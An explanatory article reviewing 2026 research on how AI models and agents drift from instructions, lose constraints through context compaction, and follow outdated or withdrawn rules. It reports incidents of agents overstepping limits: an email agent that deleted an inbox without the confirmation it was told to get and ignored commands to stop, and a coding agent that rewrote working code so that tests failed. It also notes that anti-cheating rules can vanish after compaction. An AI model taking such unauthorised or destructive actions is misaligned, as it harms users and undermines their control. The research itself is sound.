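Drift now varies by model. Six of the seven models did about as well at turn 12 as at turn 3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points. Each model had only 25 tests at each turn, so that loss amounts to two or three replies. Gemini's larger problem, which isn't drift, was that it already failed more than a third of the tests at turn 3.

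The smaller differences deserve little weight because some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scores 98.4% overall but averages 89% across the five types of rule.

The models differed more in longer conversations. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, DeepSeek-v4-Flash still succeeded in 95% of cases at turn 50, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and 32.5% for Gemini. Zhu and Yuan use the term "state integrity collapse" for cases where a model can restate a rule but no longer applies it. Of the 79 failures in the main test, 70 were of this kind, although 43 of those came from Gemini.

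Not all of these failures result from conversation length. In a further test without Gemini, models at turn 50 could restate every numerical rule but followed only 79% of them, and every such failure involved counting something inside the reply. Such counting is often difficult for language models in short conversations too. A shop whose chatbot exceeds a 120-word limit late in a chat can check how often its first replies also exceed it.

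Long working sessions can also change a model's manner. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real coding sessions, copied them at various points, and asked models unrelated questions in the copies. After hours of debugging, a model that normally denies having preferences might say that its favourite programming language is Python. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points further from their usual assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless filler of equal length.

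The models' behavior had often changed by the first point measured, and the change didn't grow steadily afterwards. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be the kind of material in the context more than the number of turns. A preference for Python breaks no written rule, but some models also became more likely to add commentary when told to output a single command, which would break software that expects only the command.

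### How compaction removes instructions

So far the instruction has stayed in the context. In very long sessions it may not, because the context has a maximum length. Compaction replaces a long session history with a summary so that work can continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The surrounding software counts the tokens in the context after each turn.
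2. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90–95% of the maximum, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. The software starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The model carries on without the old messages.

Some software also keeps the latest messages or deletes old tool outputs first. The shop's five rules survive this procedure because they are in the system prompt. A customer's request, such as "don't cancel anything until I've spoken to my husband", survives only if the summary includes it.

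In February 2026 an accident at Meta made this kind of loss widely known. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as the company's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent deleted her inbox without asking, and she had to run to its host computer to stop it. The set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

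Yue said the agent had lost her instruction in the real inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. This explanation rests on Yue's own account, but it fits the contrast between the two inboxes. She had already deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed some. Accounts of the damage differ, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, despite repeated commands to stop.

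Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The software compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
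|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in deletions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Even without the rule, most agents deleted nothing. But restating it didn't fully solve the problem, possibly because some summaries also changed the task. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

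In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into 50 long histories, giving 750 cases per condition. They did this for ordinary chat, tool use and web research. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. Practically none survived with a method that keeps just the last five turns. With GPT-5.4-mini, between 6.7% and 98% survived, depending on the type of session. Shorter histories lost fewer constraints. At 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in the tool-use sessions.

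The 17% is probably lower than what a typical user would see. To reach the required length, Wang and colleagues joined many separate conversations together, about 128 on average for ordinary chat. A summariser might reasonably treat a constraint from the first conversation as no longer in force, although the constraints were worded to apply to the rest of the session. But results weren't much better in more natural coding sessions, which started from real bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints in those sessions.

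### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Losses this large barely show up in standard benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long research and programming tasks and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both read a million tokens. But on one benchmark, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

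In the ProgramBench benchmark, agents must rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet or building a wrapper around it. The first summary of a session omitted about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, hardly any would have been left after ten. A rule that survives the first summary therefore seems fairly likely to reach the later ones, though few runs may have lasted long enough to produce ten summaries.

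Salle and colleagues explain that the scores stay high because the goal of a benchmark task is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent saves its work in files. After compaction, the agent can reopen the files to see what remains to be done. The rules against cheating exist only in the deleted messages, so it can't recover them from the files. Forgetting a ban on copying also doesn't lower a score based on whether the new program passes its tests, and copying could even raise it.

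An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary, and Salle and colleagues chose two programming tasks on which cheating is less common. The risk is greater in ordinary use, where people add instructions as they go. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer who relies on task scores could easily choose a compaction method that loses these instructions.

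### Reminders and separate lists of rules

One remedy is to repeat the rules. Zhu and Yuan placed the current rule before every request, rewrote it as a checkable condition, and had the model retry when a reply failed the check. Together, these changes raised Gemini's success rate at turn 12 from 54% to 78.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 88% to 96%. Placing the rule before each request achieved 62% of the total gain on average and used about 13% more tokens. For the shop, repeating a rule this way would be a cheap way to protect it if it often fails late in conversations.

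Leins and colleagues found that reminders sent when a model started to drift worked no better than reminders sent at fixed points. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms every four turns, and the drift reminders were sent only when these ratings had changed by a certain amount. A fixed schedule is much simpler and seems good enough.

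The reminder's content mattered more. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced drift by 22–27%, and repeating the full description of the student reduced it by 35–38%. Drift fell by 87% when another model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction. The comparison is biased towards these corrections, because the model that wrote them had access to the ratings used to measure success. Still, telling an assistant that its last three replies were too long may well work better than repeating all five rules.

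In the coding sessions, a single short exchange restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues tested. The exchange reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the desired format. Unrelated exchanges also had some effect, so part of the benefit may come from the interruption itself.

Reminders can't help with a rule that the software has already lost. Wang and colleagues therefore had a program extract the user's constraints from the history, store them separately and add them after each summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints in all three types of session, and models chose the compliant option in 93–96% of test questions. Telling the summariser to preserve constraints kept fewer than 40% in ordinary chat. The shop can get the same protection for rules it knows in advance by putting them in the system prompt, which the software copies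 into each new context.

A separate list of rules needs updating whenever a rule changes. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in five scenarios where a user withdrew or revised a rule partway through a conversation. Without a reminder, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies (2.9%). When the software added a reminder that still contained the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35 (74.3%). In one case, the user had changed the required last word of each reply from END to DONE, and the outdated reminder led to the use of END again. These errors were partly understandable, since the reminder presented the old rule as still in force. When the reminder contained the new rule, none of the 35 replies followed the old one.

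## Whether models follow updated rules and facts

An old rule can stay in the context even without an outdated reminder. Suppose the shop cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14. New customers get a system prompt that mentions only the 14 days. But in a conversation already under way, the assistant's earlier replies still mention 30 days and the announcement of the new limit comes later, so the model has to use the later of the two limits.

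Two kinds of error can follow. An old-value error means giving an old value of the right variable although the current value is in the context, such as telling a customer that the limit is 30 days. A relapse means acting on a withdrawn or replaced rule, such as approving a refund on day 20. An assistant can state the new limit correctly and still approve that refund.

### Old values compete with the current one

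In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) studied old-value errors with a benchmark called CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory). In its simplest task, a variable's value changes several times among unrelated lines, and a question at the end asks for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed, even in long prompts, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 gave an old value of the right variable, and the other two gave some other value from the context.

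When the model answered with an old value, it most often chose the most recent one. With two old values in the context, it did so in all 54 of these errors. With eight, it did so in 44% of them, compared with 12.5% if it had chosen among the old values at random. If the shop had gone from 30 days to 21 and then to 14, a wrong answer would more likely be 21 than 30.

Larger models can handle more updates before they make errors. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters still made some errors when the current value followed 64 old ones, although they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when the variable didn't change. After 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when allowed to reason briefly. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. A shop's refund limit won't change 256 times in one conversation, so simple overwriting is unlikely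 to cause errors if the shop uses a recent model.

Small models have more trouble when the old value comes up again after the update. In conversations about preferences, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 75–95% of cases if somebody had repeated it shortly before the question, compared with 16% in a similar condition without the repetition. Some of these errors are understandable, because a person who mentions visual learning again may have gone back to preferring it. But the rate was still about 25% when the repetition stated that the old choice no longer applied. When Guo and colleagues moved this statement closer to the question and kept the messages identical, the error rate rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o made no old-value errors in either arrangement. A shop that uses a small model would do better to announce "the limit is 14 days" than "the limit is no longer 30 days", although customers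 may still mention the old limit themselves.

The format of a test can hide how often a model relies on old preferences. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82% of its errors when writing and 29% when choosing.

### Why a model can miss an update it has read

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered with an old value even though the current one was still available internally just before the answer. Guo and colleagues found this using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%, out of 21 candidates. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave only 3–6%. However, a probe can't show that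 the model was using the current value.

Old and new values seem to compete for the model's attention. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points larger when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was about 1 point and could be chance, so this explanation is better supported for Qwen. Some causal evidence comes from Pythia-160M, a very small model that makes the same errors. Switching off the parts of its attention that favoured old values corrected 38% of these errors, compared with 9% for randomly chosen parts.

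Simple arithmetic shows how old values can win together even if none of them wins alone. Attention uses the same softmax formula that turns scores into token probabilities. Suppose the current value scores Δ units above each of k old values, and all the old values have equal scores. The current value's share of the attention they receive is then

share = e^Δ / (e^Δ + k)

With a lead of one unit, the share falls quickly as old values accumulate.

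| Old values in the context | Share of the current value | Combined share of the old values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

The current value's score is the same in every row. For the current value to keep 90% of the attention, its score would have to exceed each old value's by about 4.3 units when there are eight old values and about 6.4 units when there are 64.

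Guo and colleagues treat these shares as the probabilities of each answer in a model with one layer. Real models have many layers, which can turn one answer's small lead into near certainty. With eight old values, each gets only about 9%, so a model that always chose the most likely answer would still choose the current value. The formula also gives every old value the same share, but models choose the recent ones more often. The formula helps explain why repeated updates cause errors, but it can't predict how many.

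The study also tested two remedies. In both, a program worked out the current value from the conversation. It then either inserted that value as a reminder just before the question or shifted the model's attention from the old values to the current one. The table shows accuracy on conversations that often lead models to answer with an old value.

| Model | No help | Reminder | Shifted attention |
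|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 98% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 69% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 65% | 89% |

Both Llama models still got about a third of the questions wrong when the correct answer appeared immediately before the question. Shifting the models' attention worked better for them, but it requires access to a model's internals and separate tuning for each model. A simpler version with a fixed shift had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B. The shop's software has the refund limit, so it could easily insert a reminder, but the shop would have to test how well its own model responds.

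In Pythia-160M, repairing the model's internal record of an update corrected 93% of errors when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9% when more conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. This is a reason to put a reminder next to the question rather than next to the original announcement.

### Updates that need calculation

Today's frontier models can still fail to work out the current state from a long list of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs of a warehouse or a software-release system. Each log starts with 16 slots, each holding one item, and then lists 2,048 operations. An operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, but it counts only if the log marks it as committed and in production. The model must say which item is in a given slot at the end.

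GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of the 40 questions right, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents. Nine of Opus's 22 misses were answers cut off by the output limit, so it was right on 58% of the questions it finished.

These failures differ from telling a customer the wrong refund limit, because no line in the log states the answer. In one failed case, Opus correctly followed an item back through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot at the next one. At that rate, a full log involves roughly 280 moves of the item. Getting 58% of such chains right requires about 99.8% accuracy per move, so even rare slips make many chains fail. All 13 of Opus's completed wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence that old values attracted the model, because with only 16 items and so many moves, nearly any wrong answer would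 do the same.

The models did this without tools, but an agent that can run code could replay the log with a short program. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four pilot logs, but it got all four right when a correct list of the contents appeared before the last 512 operations. So if a customer changes an order a dozen times, the shop's software should show the assistant the current order, not just the list of changes.

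Guo and colleagues got a much more reassuring result from a different test. In its 24 buying and scheduling scenarios, the user revised constraints such as a budget, and only one action was best under the final version. Four reasoning models received 96 prompts each, with the full history, and each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of them. All the other prompts produced no usable answer, because of a wrong format, a cut-off reply or a failed request.

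In this test, models could read the latest version of each constraint directly, and the longest histories contained 96 instructions. Changing a refund limit is much closer to this than to a task with 2,048 dependent operations, so a current reasoning model should usually apply the new limit correctly if the announcement is clear.

### Rules that outlive their withdrawal

A rule may be withdrawn without being replaced. If the shop drops its 120-word limit, the assistant has to stop applying it. In a 2026 study of code-writing conversations, Zhu called a model's tendency to keep following a withdrawn rule "revocation inertia". According to Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, Zhu found that this rose from 1% to 40% in a model with 8 billion weights as the number of rules grew. Zhu's remedy, ReBIND, keeps a list of rules outside the model and adds the current ones to every request, at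 about 1.5 times the usual cost.

Varshney and Yadav tried to teach a model to keep such a list itself. In their test conversations of four to eight turns, the user adds, amends and withdraws rules about format. A user might ask for at most 80 words, change that to 50, and later drop the limit. After every turn, a program works out which rules are active and which are withdrawn. The relapse rate is the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still satisfies, excluding rules that replies often satisfy by accident, such as a ban on the word "very".

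The first method was simply to ask Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current rules before each answer. The model then followed 59% of active rules, down from 79%, and its relapse rate rose from 11% to 16%. Its lists were completely correct in only 0.3% of turns. They omitted rules, included rules the model had made up from the content of the task, and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn. Answering with a wrong list in context was probably worse than answering with no list.

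Next they trained the model on correct lists and on replies that obeyed them, then on those of its own outputs that passed every check. The model then wrote a fully correct list in 92% of turns when the test used only familiar types of rule, and in about half of turns when it included some new types. But it relapsed almost twice as often as before. The table shows results for the test with some new types of rule.

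| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Active rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 13% |
| Trained to track rules | 85% | 25% |
| The same, then trained on relapses | 83% | 9% |
| Original, given a correct list of active rules | 88% | 15% |
| Original, given a correct list that also names withdrawn rules | 87% | 38% |

The likely reason is that every training example showed a model following rules. The checks removed replies that relapsed, so the training data contained no relapses marked as wrong. Practice in following rules seems to have made the model more likely to keep following withdrawn ones too. Even training on single requests, which contain no withdrawn rules, raised relapse to 16%. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen2.5-7B relapsed in 23% of cases before this training and 22% after it.

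A short round of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, reduced relapse to 9%. In about 70% of the 931 pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check. The lists the model wrote became no more accurate, so it had learned to act on what it was already writing down. Randomly swapping the labels in half of the pairs removed the benefit, and training on pairs that dealt only with active rules raised relapse to 28%.

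As the last row of the table shows, listing the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them nearly tripled relapse. As with the old preferences, a small model does better when the old rule is removed from the text entirely.

The training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. On a benchmark where rules only accumulate, its accuracy at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models recovered most of these losses, but relapse rose back to 15%. In a second training run, relapse was again lower than in the original model, but the difference could be due to chance.

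All of these results come from testing format rules on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Varshney and Yadav note that stronger models may already relapse very rarely. Zhu and Yuan's tests support this, since newer models hardly ever relapsed without an outdated reminder.

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, used a similar approach on models with up to 32 billion weights and a more detailed list. Each instruction has one of six states:

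- active
- superseded by a newer instruction
- revoked
- expired
- dormant, because its condition isn't met
- in conflict with a higher-ranking instruction

This separates "skip the table this once", after which the original rule must apply again, from "stop using tables". A simple list of active rules could easily confuse the two. The training rewarded correct lists and penalised replies that followed lapsed instructions, so it included the signal that the first stages of StateWise lacked.

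The trained models improved on all five public benchmarks, by 6 to 13 points on average. In one 30-turn test, the original models lost 16 to 33 points of accuracy between the first and last scored turns, while the trained ones lost about 3. Yang presents this as evidence that the models cope with changing instructions, but the test sets three rules at the start and never changes them, so it measures drift from fixed rules. It suggests that a model trained to write down its rules forgets them less. The main results don't include a separate relapse rate.

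### Adding rules, replacing them and switching examples

The 30-turn test comes from a larger benchmark that also contains changing rules. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took 1,446 constraints from real conversations with chatbots in order to use requests that people really make. They then simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, and a judge model checked whether each reply satisfied every rule in force.

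| Rules in the conversation | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| One rule at first, with two more added later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

Part of the 63% comes from simply having more rules to follow. But even after the third rule arrived, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start. Rules scattered through a conversation therefore seem harder to follow than the same number in one place. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, showed the same pattern, losing 25% with three initial rules and 40% when rules were added later.

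By contrast, each time a new rule replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, though it then often fell faster than it had the first time. This is good news for a shop that changes its refund limit, because it shows that new rules take effect. However, the judge checked only the current rule, so the recovery doesn't show whether models stopped following the old one. The new rule was drawn at random and might not conflict with the old rule. If "write in capital letters" replaces "end with a question", a reply can do both and still count as a success.

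Examples can also keep affecting a model's outputs after the rule they illustrate has changed. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the outputs of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave the models up to 20 examples of one type of function, followed by up to 20 of the other. The more linear examples came first, the larger the errors on the quadratic function. Quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each one helped less than the one before. The same happened when the quadratic examples came first and the linear ones second.

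How well the models recovered after a switch depended on how they were trained. Models that had trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples, but they did much worse after a switch back. Models that had trained on both kinds in random order recovered least. None of the models had seen a switch within a single sequence during training, and nothing in the input announced one, so there was little to make them discard the earlier examples. Rød and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to frontier models.

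The effect plausibly runs in the same direction in larger models, since Bigelow and colleagues could predict behaviour by adding up the evidence from examples. If the shop's prompt contains a sample conversation in which the assistant grants a refund on day 20, the shop should replace that conversation when it introduces the 14-day limit.

### Goals revised halfway through a task

An agent that receives a new instruction has usually done some work already and must decide how much of it is still useful. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 tasks on websites. For instance, a user asks for a daytime flight. Once the agent has found some, the user adds that it must be nonstop, or says that an overnight flight is acceptable if daytime ones cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a certain stage of the task, so fast and slow agents receive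 it at comparable points.

Five recent models fully completed between 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of the tasks. The revisions may not be the main reason for these low rates. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that stated all the requirements at the start. Spreading them out improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. They didn't run this comparison for tasks in which the user replaced a requirement, where one would expect more harm.

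Models could react appropriately to a revision and still fail to satisfy it in the end. Each of the five models adjusted its behaviour appropriately right after 67–69% of revisions, but the models were only slightly more likely to satisfy those revisions in the end than the ones they had initially ignored. In one case, an agent correctly recognised that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose a more expensive one.

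Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of passing on a revision, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a subset of the tasks.

| What the software did at each revision | Requirements satisfied | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added it to the existing conversation | 65% | 50 |
| Rewrote all instructions so far as one | 72% | 45 |
| Cleared the conversation history | 65% | 54 |
| Restarted the browser | 59% | 60 |
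| Restarted the browser and rewrote the instructions | 53% | 62 |

Rewriting the instructions helped as long as the agent could continue from where it was. Restarting the browser threw away finished work, a serious loss when an agent has only 100 steps. The comparison covers only one model, but the best method is easy to apply. If a customer changes her mind for the third time, the shop's software could replace her three requests with one up-to-date version and leave her basket as it is.

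### Moderation policies written as prompts

In policy-as-prompt, a social media platform gives a language model its written content policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the approach appeals to platforms because moderators can change the system by editing a sentence, without retraining a model. This is especially attractive because platforms revise their rules often.

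The paper argues that a prompt alone is still not enough. A platform's instructions rank below those of the company that made the model, and a model can't take responsibility for a decision when a user appeals. New wording also needs drafting and testing, which uses up some of the time saved. These points are sensible, but this is a position paper, and it relies on earlier research for its claim that prompts are unreliable.

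In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model follows an edited policy. Their model, a classifier with 2 billion weights, reviews an agent's actions. It reads the policy as text but gives two verdicts instead of writing an answer: "compliant" or "violation", and "safe" or "unsafe". Without changing the model, they edited five kinds of rule, for example by shortening a data retention period from 90 days to 30. They then checked 30 actions whose verdict should change and 30 whose verdict should stay the same.

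| Verdict | Correct where it should change | Correct where it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The first verdict remained "compliant" for all six actions affected by the shorter retention limit. The second changed correctly for those six, but it also marked as unsafe six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which both limits allow. A system that compared the numbers properly would not make that mistake, so the correct verdicts on this rule may be partly due to luck. When Hu and colleagues split a category in two, the classifier also misjudged all four actions that depended on the new distinction.

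This is a small test of a small model, and a large reasoning model would probably compare 14 with 30 correctly. But the shop's change is almost the same edit, so the result is a good reason to check requests on both sides of the new limit. After the limit falls to 14 days, the assistant should decline a request on day 20 and still approve one on day 10.

Other evidence seems to suggest that moderation by prompt is very stable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Bluesky posts and gave models the platform's policy at four levels of detail, from bare definitions of the forbidden categories to the full text with reasons and exceptions. Between 95% and 96% of a model's judgements stayed the same across the levels.

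Yet the more detailed rules also roughly halved the share of ordinary posts that models flagged. Both findings can be true because harmful posts are rare. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under the short policy and only 40 of those 80 under the long one, 96% of its judgements are unchanged, but it flags half as many posts. The extra detail made the models more accurate, mostly by preventing unnecessary flags.

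The stability is also weak evidence about how models handle edited rules, since every version described the same policy. A model that ignored most of the text would look stable too. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to name the rules behind their decisions, 40% of the policy's 177 rules never came up. Some of these rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a platform that edits one of them shouldn't assume that the model's decisions will change. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, did much worse than the general model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one set of rules may make a model less responsive to another.

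One alternative is to keep the policy out of the prompt. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with a library of past cases and takes a vote among the labels of the most similar ones. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models. This avoids competition between old and new wording, but moderators have to find every affected case, and any they miss will still contribute an outdated label to new verdicts.

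To test the system, Lu and colleagues labelled 50,000 posts under both an old and a new policy, and the label changed for 10,000 of them. A system that ignored the new policy could therefore still be right on 80% of the posts. The shop's test of its new limit could be misleading for the same reason. Only requests made between day 15 and day 30 should get a different answer, so if most of the test customers ask within a week of delivery, an assistant that still applies the 30-day rule will pass most of the tests.

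## What happens when circumstances change but the instructions do not

When the shop cuts its refund limit, whoever makes that decision can edit the prompt the same day. Other lines in the prompt go out of date without anyone deciding anything. Suppose the system prompt says "Tell customers that parcels arrive within three days", and the courier then starts taking five. The shop hasn't changed any policy, so nobody thinks to update the prompt, and the assistant keeps promising three days.

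### Rules and descriptions

The refund rule and the delivery line are both commands, but only the delivery line can become false. The shop sets the 30-day refund limit by writing it down, so the limit holds until the shop changes it, even if it is unwise or badly worded. The delivery line depends on the courier's speed, which the shop doesn't control.

Software projects have the same problem. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI read an instruction file at the start of every session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that these files mix rules with descriptions of the project that are worded as rules. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and no change to the code can make it false. "Use print() for progress messages" usually records how the project displayed messages when somebody wrote the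 line. If the team later switches to logging, a more elaborate way of recording messages, the line no longer describes the project but still reads as an instruction to use print().

A line's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. A team that had just decided to move from logging to print would write the same line, and then the file would be right and the code out of date. An agent can find the mismatch by comparing the file with the code, but it can't tell from the mismatch alone which one to correct.

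Outdated instruction files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories (shared collections of code) in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed since they were added, though some may still be accurate. In another survey, a program checked 356 public repositories and found that 23% had instruction files with apparent references to missing code.

### Coding agents with an outdated file

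Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code consistently used another. The prompt for each project described only a new feature, and adding it meant choosing between the two conventions four or five times. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as print or logging. Each kind appeared in both directions, with the instructions specifying print in some projects and logging in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't produce the result. Claude Code and Codex CLI each worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total.

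In one condition, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all projects, contained an extra sentence. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
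| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md" (the instruction file), as if the working code were the mistake. A developer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file. Codex CLI hardly ever mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

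The extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. It also stopped the rewriting, and the tests passed in all 160 runs that included it. The projects were small and the study covers only two agents, but a rise of 87 points is too large to be due to chance.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy. The agent software puts the instruction file into a user message, which ranks above the tool outputs where the model sees the code. This ranking protects models from commands planted in tool outputs, but here it gives an outdated line priority over the code it once described. As this explanation predicts, agents followed the file even after noticing the conflict, and a sentence with the rank of an instruction reversed the outcome.

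Other explanations make the same predictions, however. The hierarchy ranks competing instructions, and ordinary code contains none. A model may follow the file because no other text tells it which convention to use. It may also give more weight to explicit statements than to patterns it has to infer, or favor whatever it reads first. A sentence about this kind of conflict should work in any of these cases. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that agents follow a written standard over contradictory code, but they left open whether authority, form or reading order was responsible. A further test could move the line about print into an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If authority is the cause, the line should lose much of its effect there.

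Priority is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on choices about money and about configuration, although those lines had the same priority as all the others, so the content of a line must also matter.

### When the file is right and the code is wrong

In every project that Xu and Wu tested, the file was the outdated source. Their sentence might do harm where the code is at fault. Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents without such a sentence, both on conflicts where the written standard was more sensible than the code and on conflicts where it demanded the worse practice. In one example of the first kind, the standard required whole cents for amounts of money, while the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials.

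This habit is useful when the standard is right, because the agent then writes good code even in a project full of bad code. With the extra sentence, the agent would probably copy the rounding errors into the new feature. A team halfway through moving to a new convention would have the same problem, because most of its code would still be in the old style. The request to point out inconsistencies would limit the damage only if somebody read the reports. The extra sentence therefore suits projects where the code is more likely to be current than the file.

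A more selective approach would be to label each line as a rule or a description and tell the agent to check only the descriptions. The shop could list its delivery time under "facts that may change" and tell the agent to rely on the courier's tracking system if the two differ. Neither study tested such labels.

Deleting the outdated file is another option, because having no standard is better than having a wrong one. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when given a correct standard, 33% when given none and 0% when given a wrong one. The 33% is surprisingly low, because the code in that condition consistently showed the better practice. Agents seem to need to be told to copy existing code, which may be why the sentence worked so well for Xu and Wu. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only rough.

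### What outdated commands cost

An outdated convention causes no error, since new code that uses print still runs, but an outdated command usually fails when the agent tries it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects, each of which named a file or folder that had since moved. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed 22 small bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

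| What the line gives | Outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

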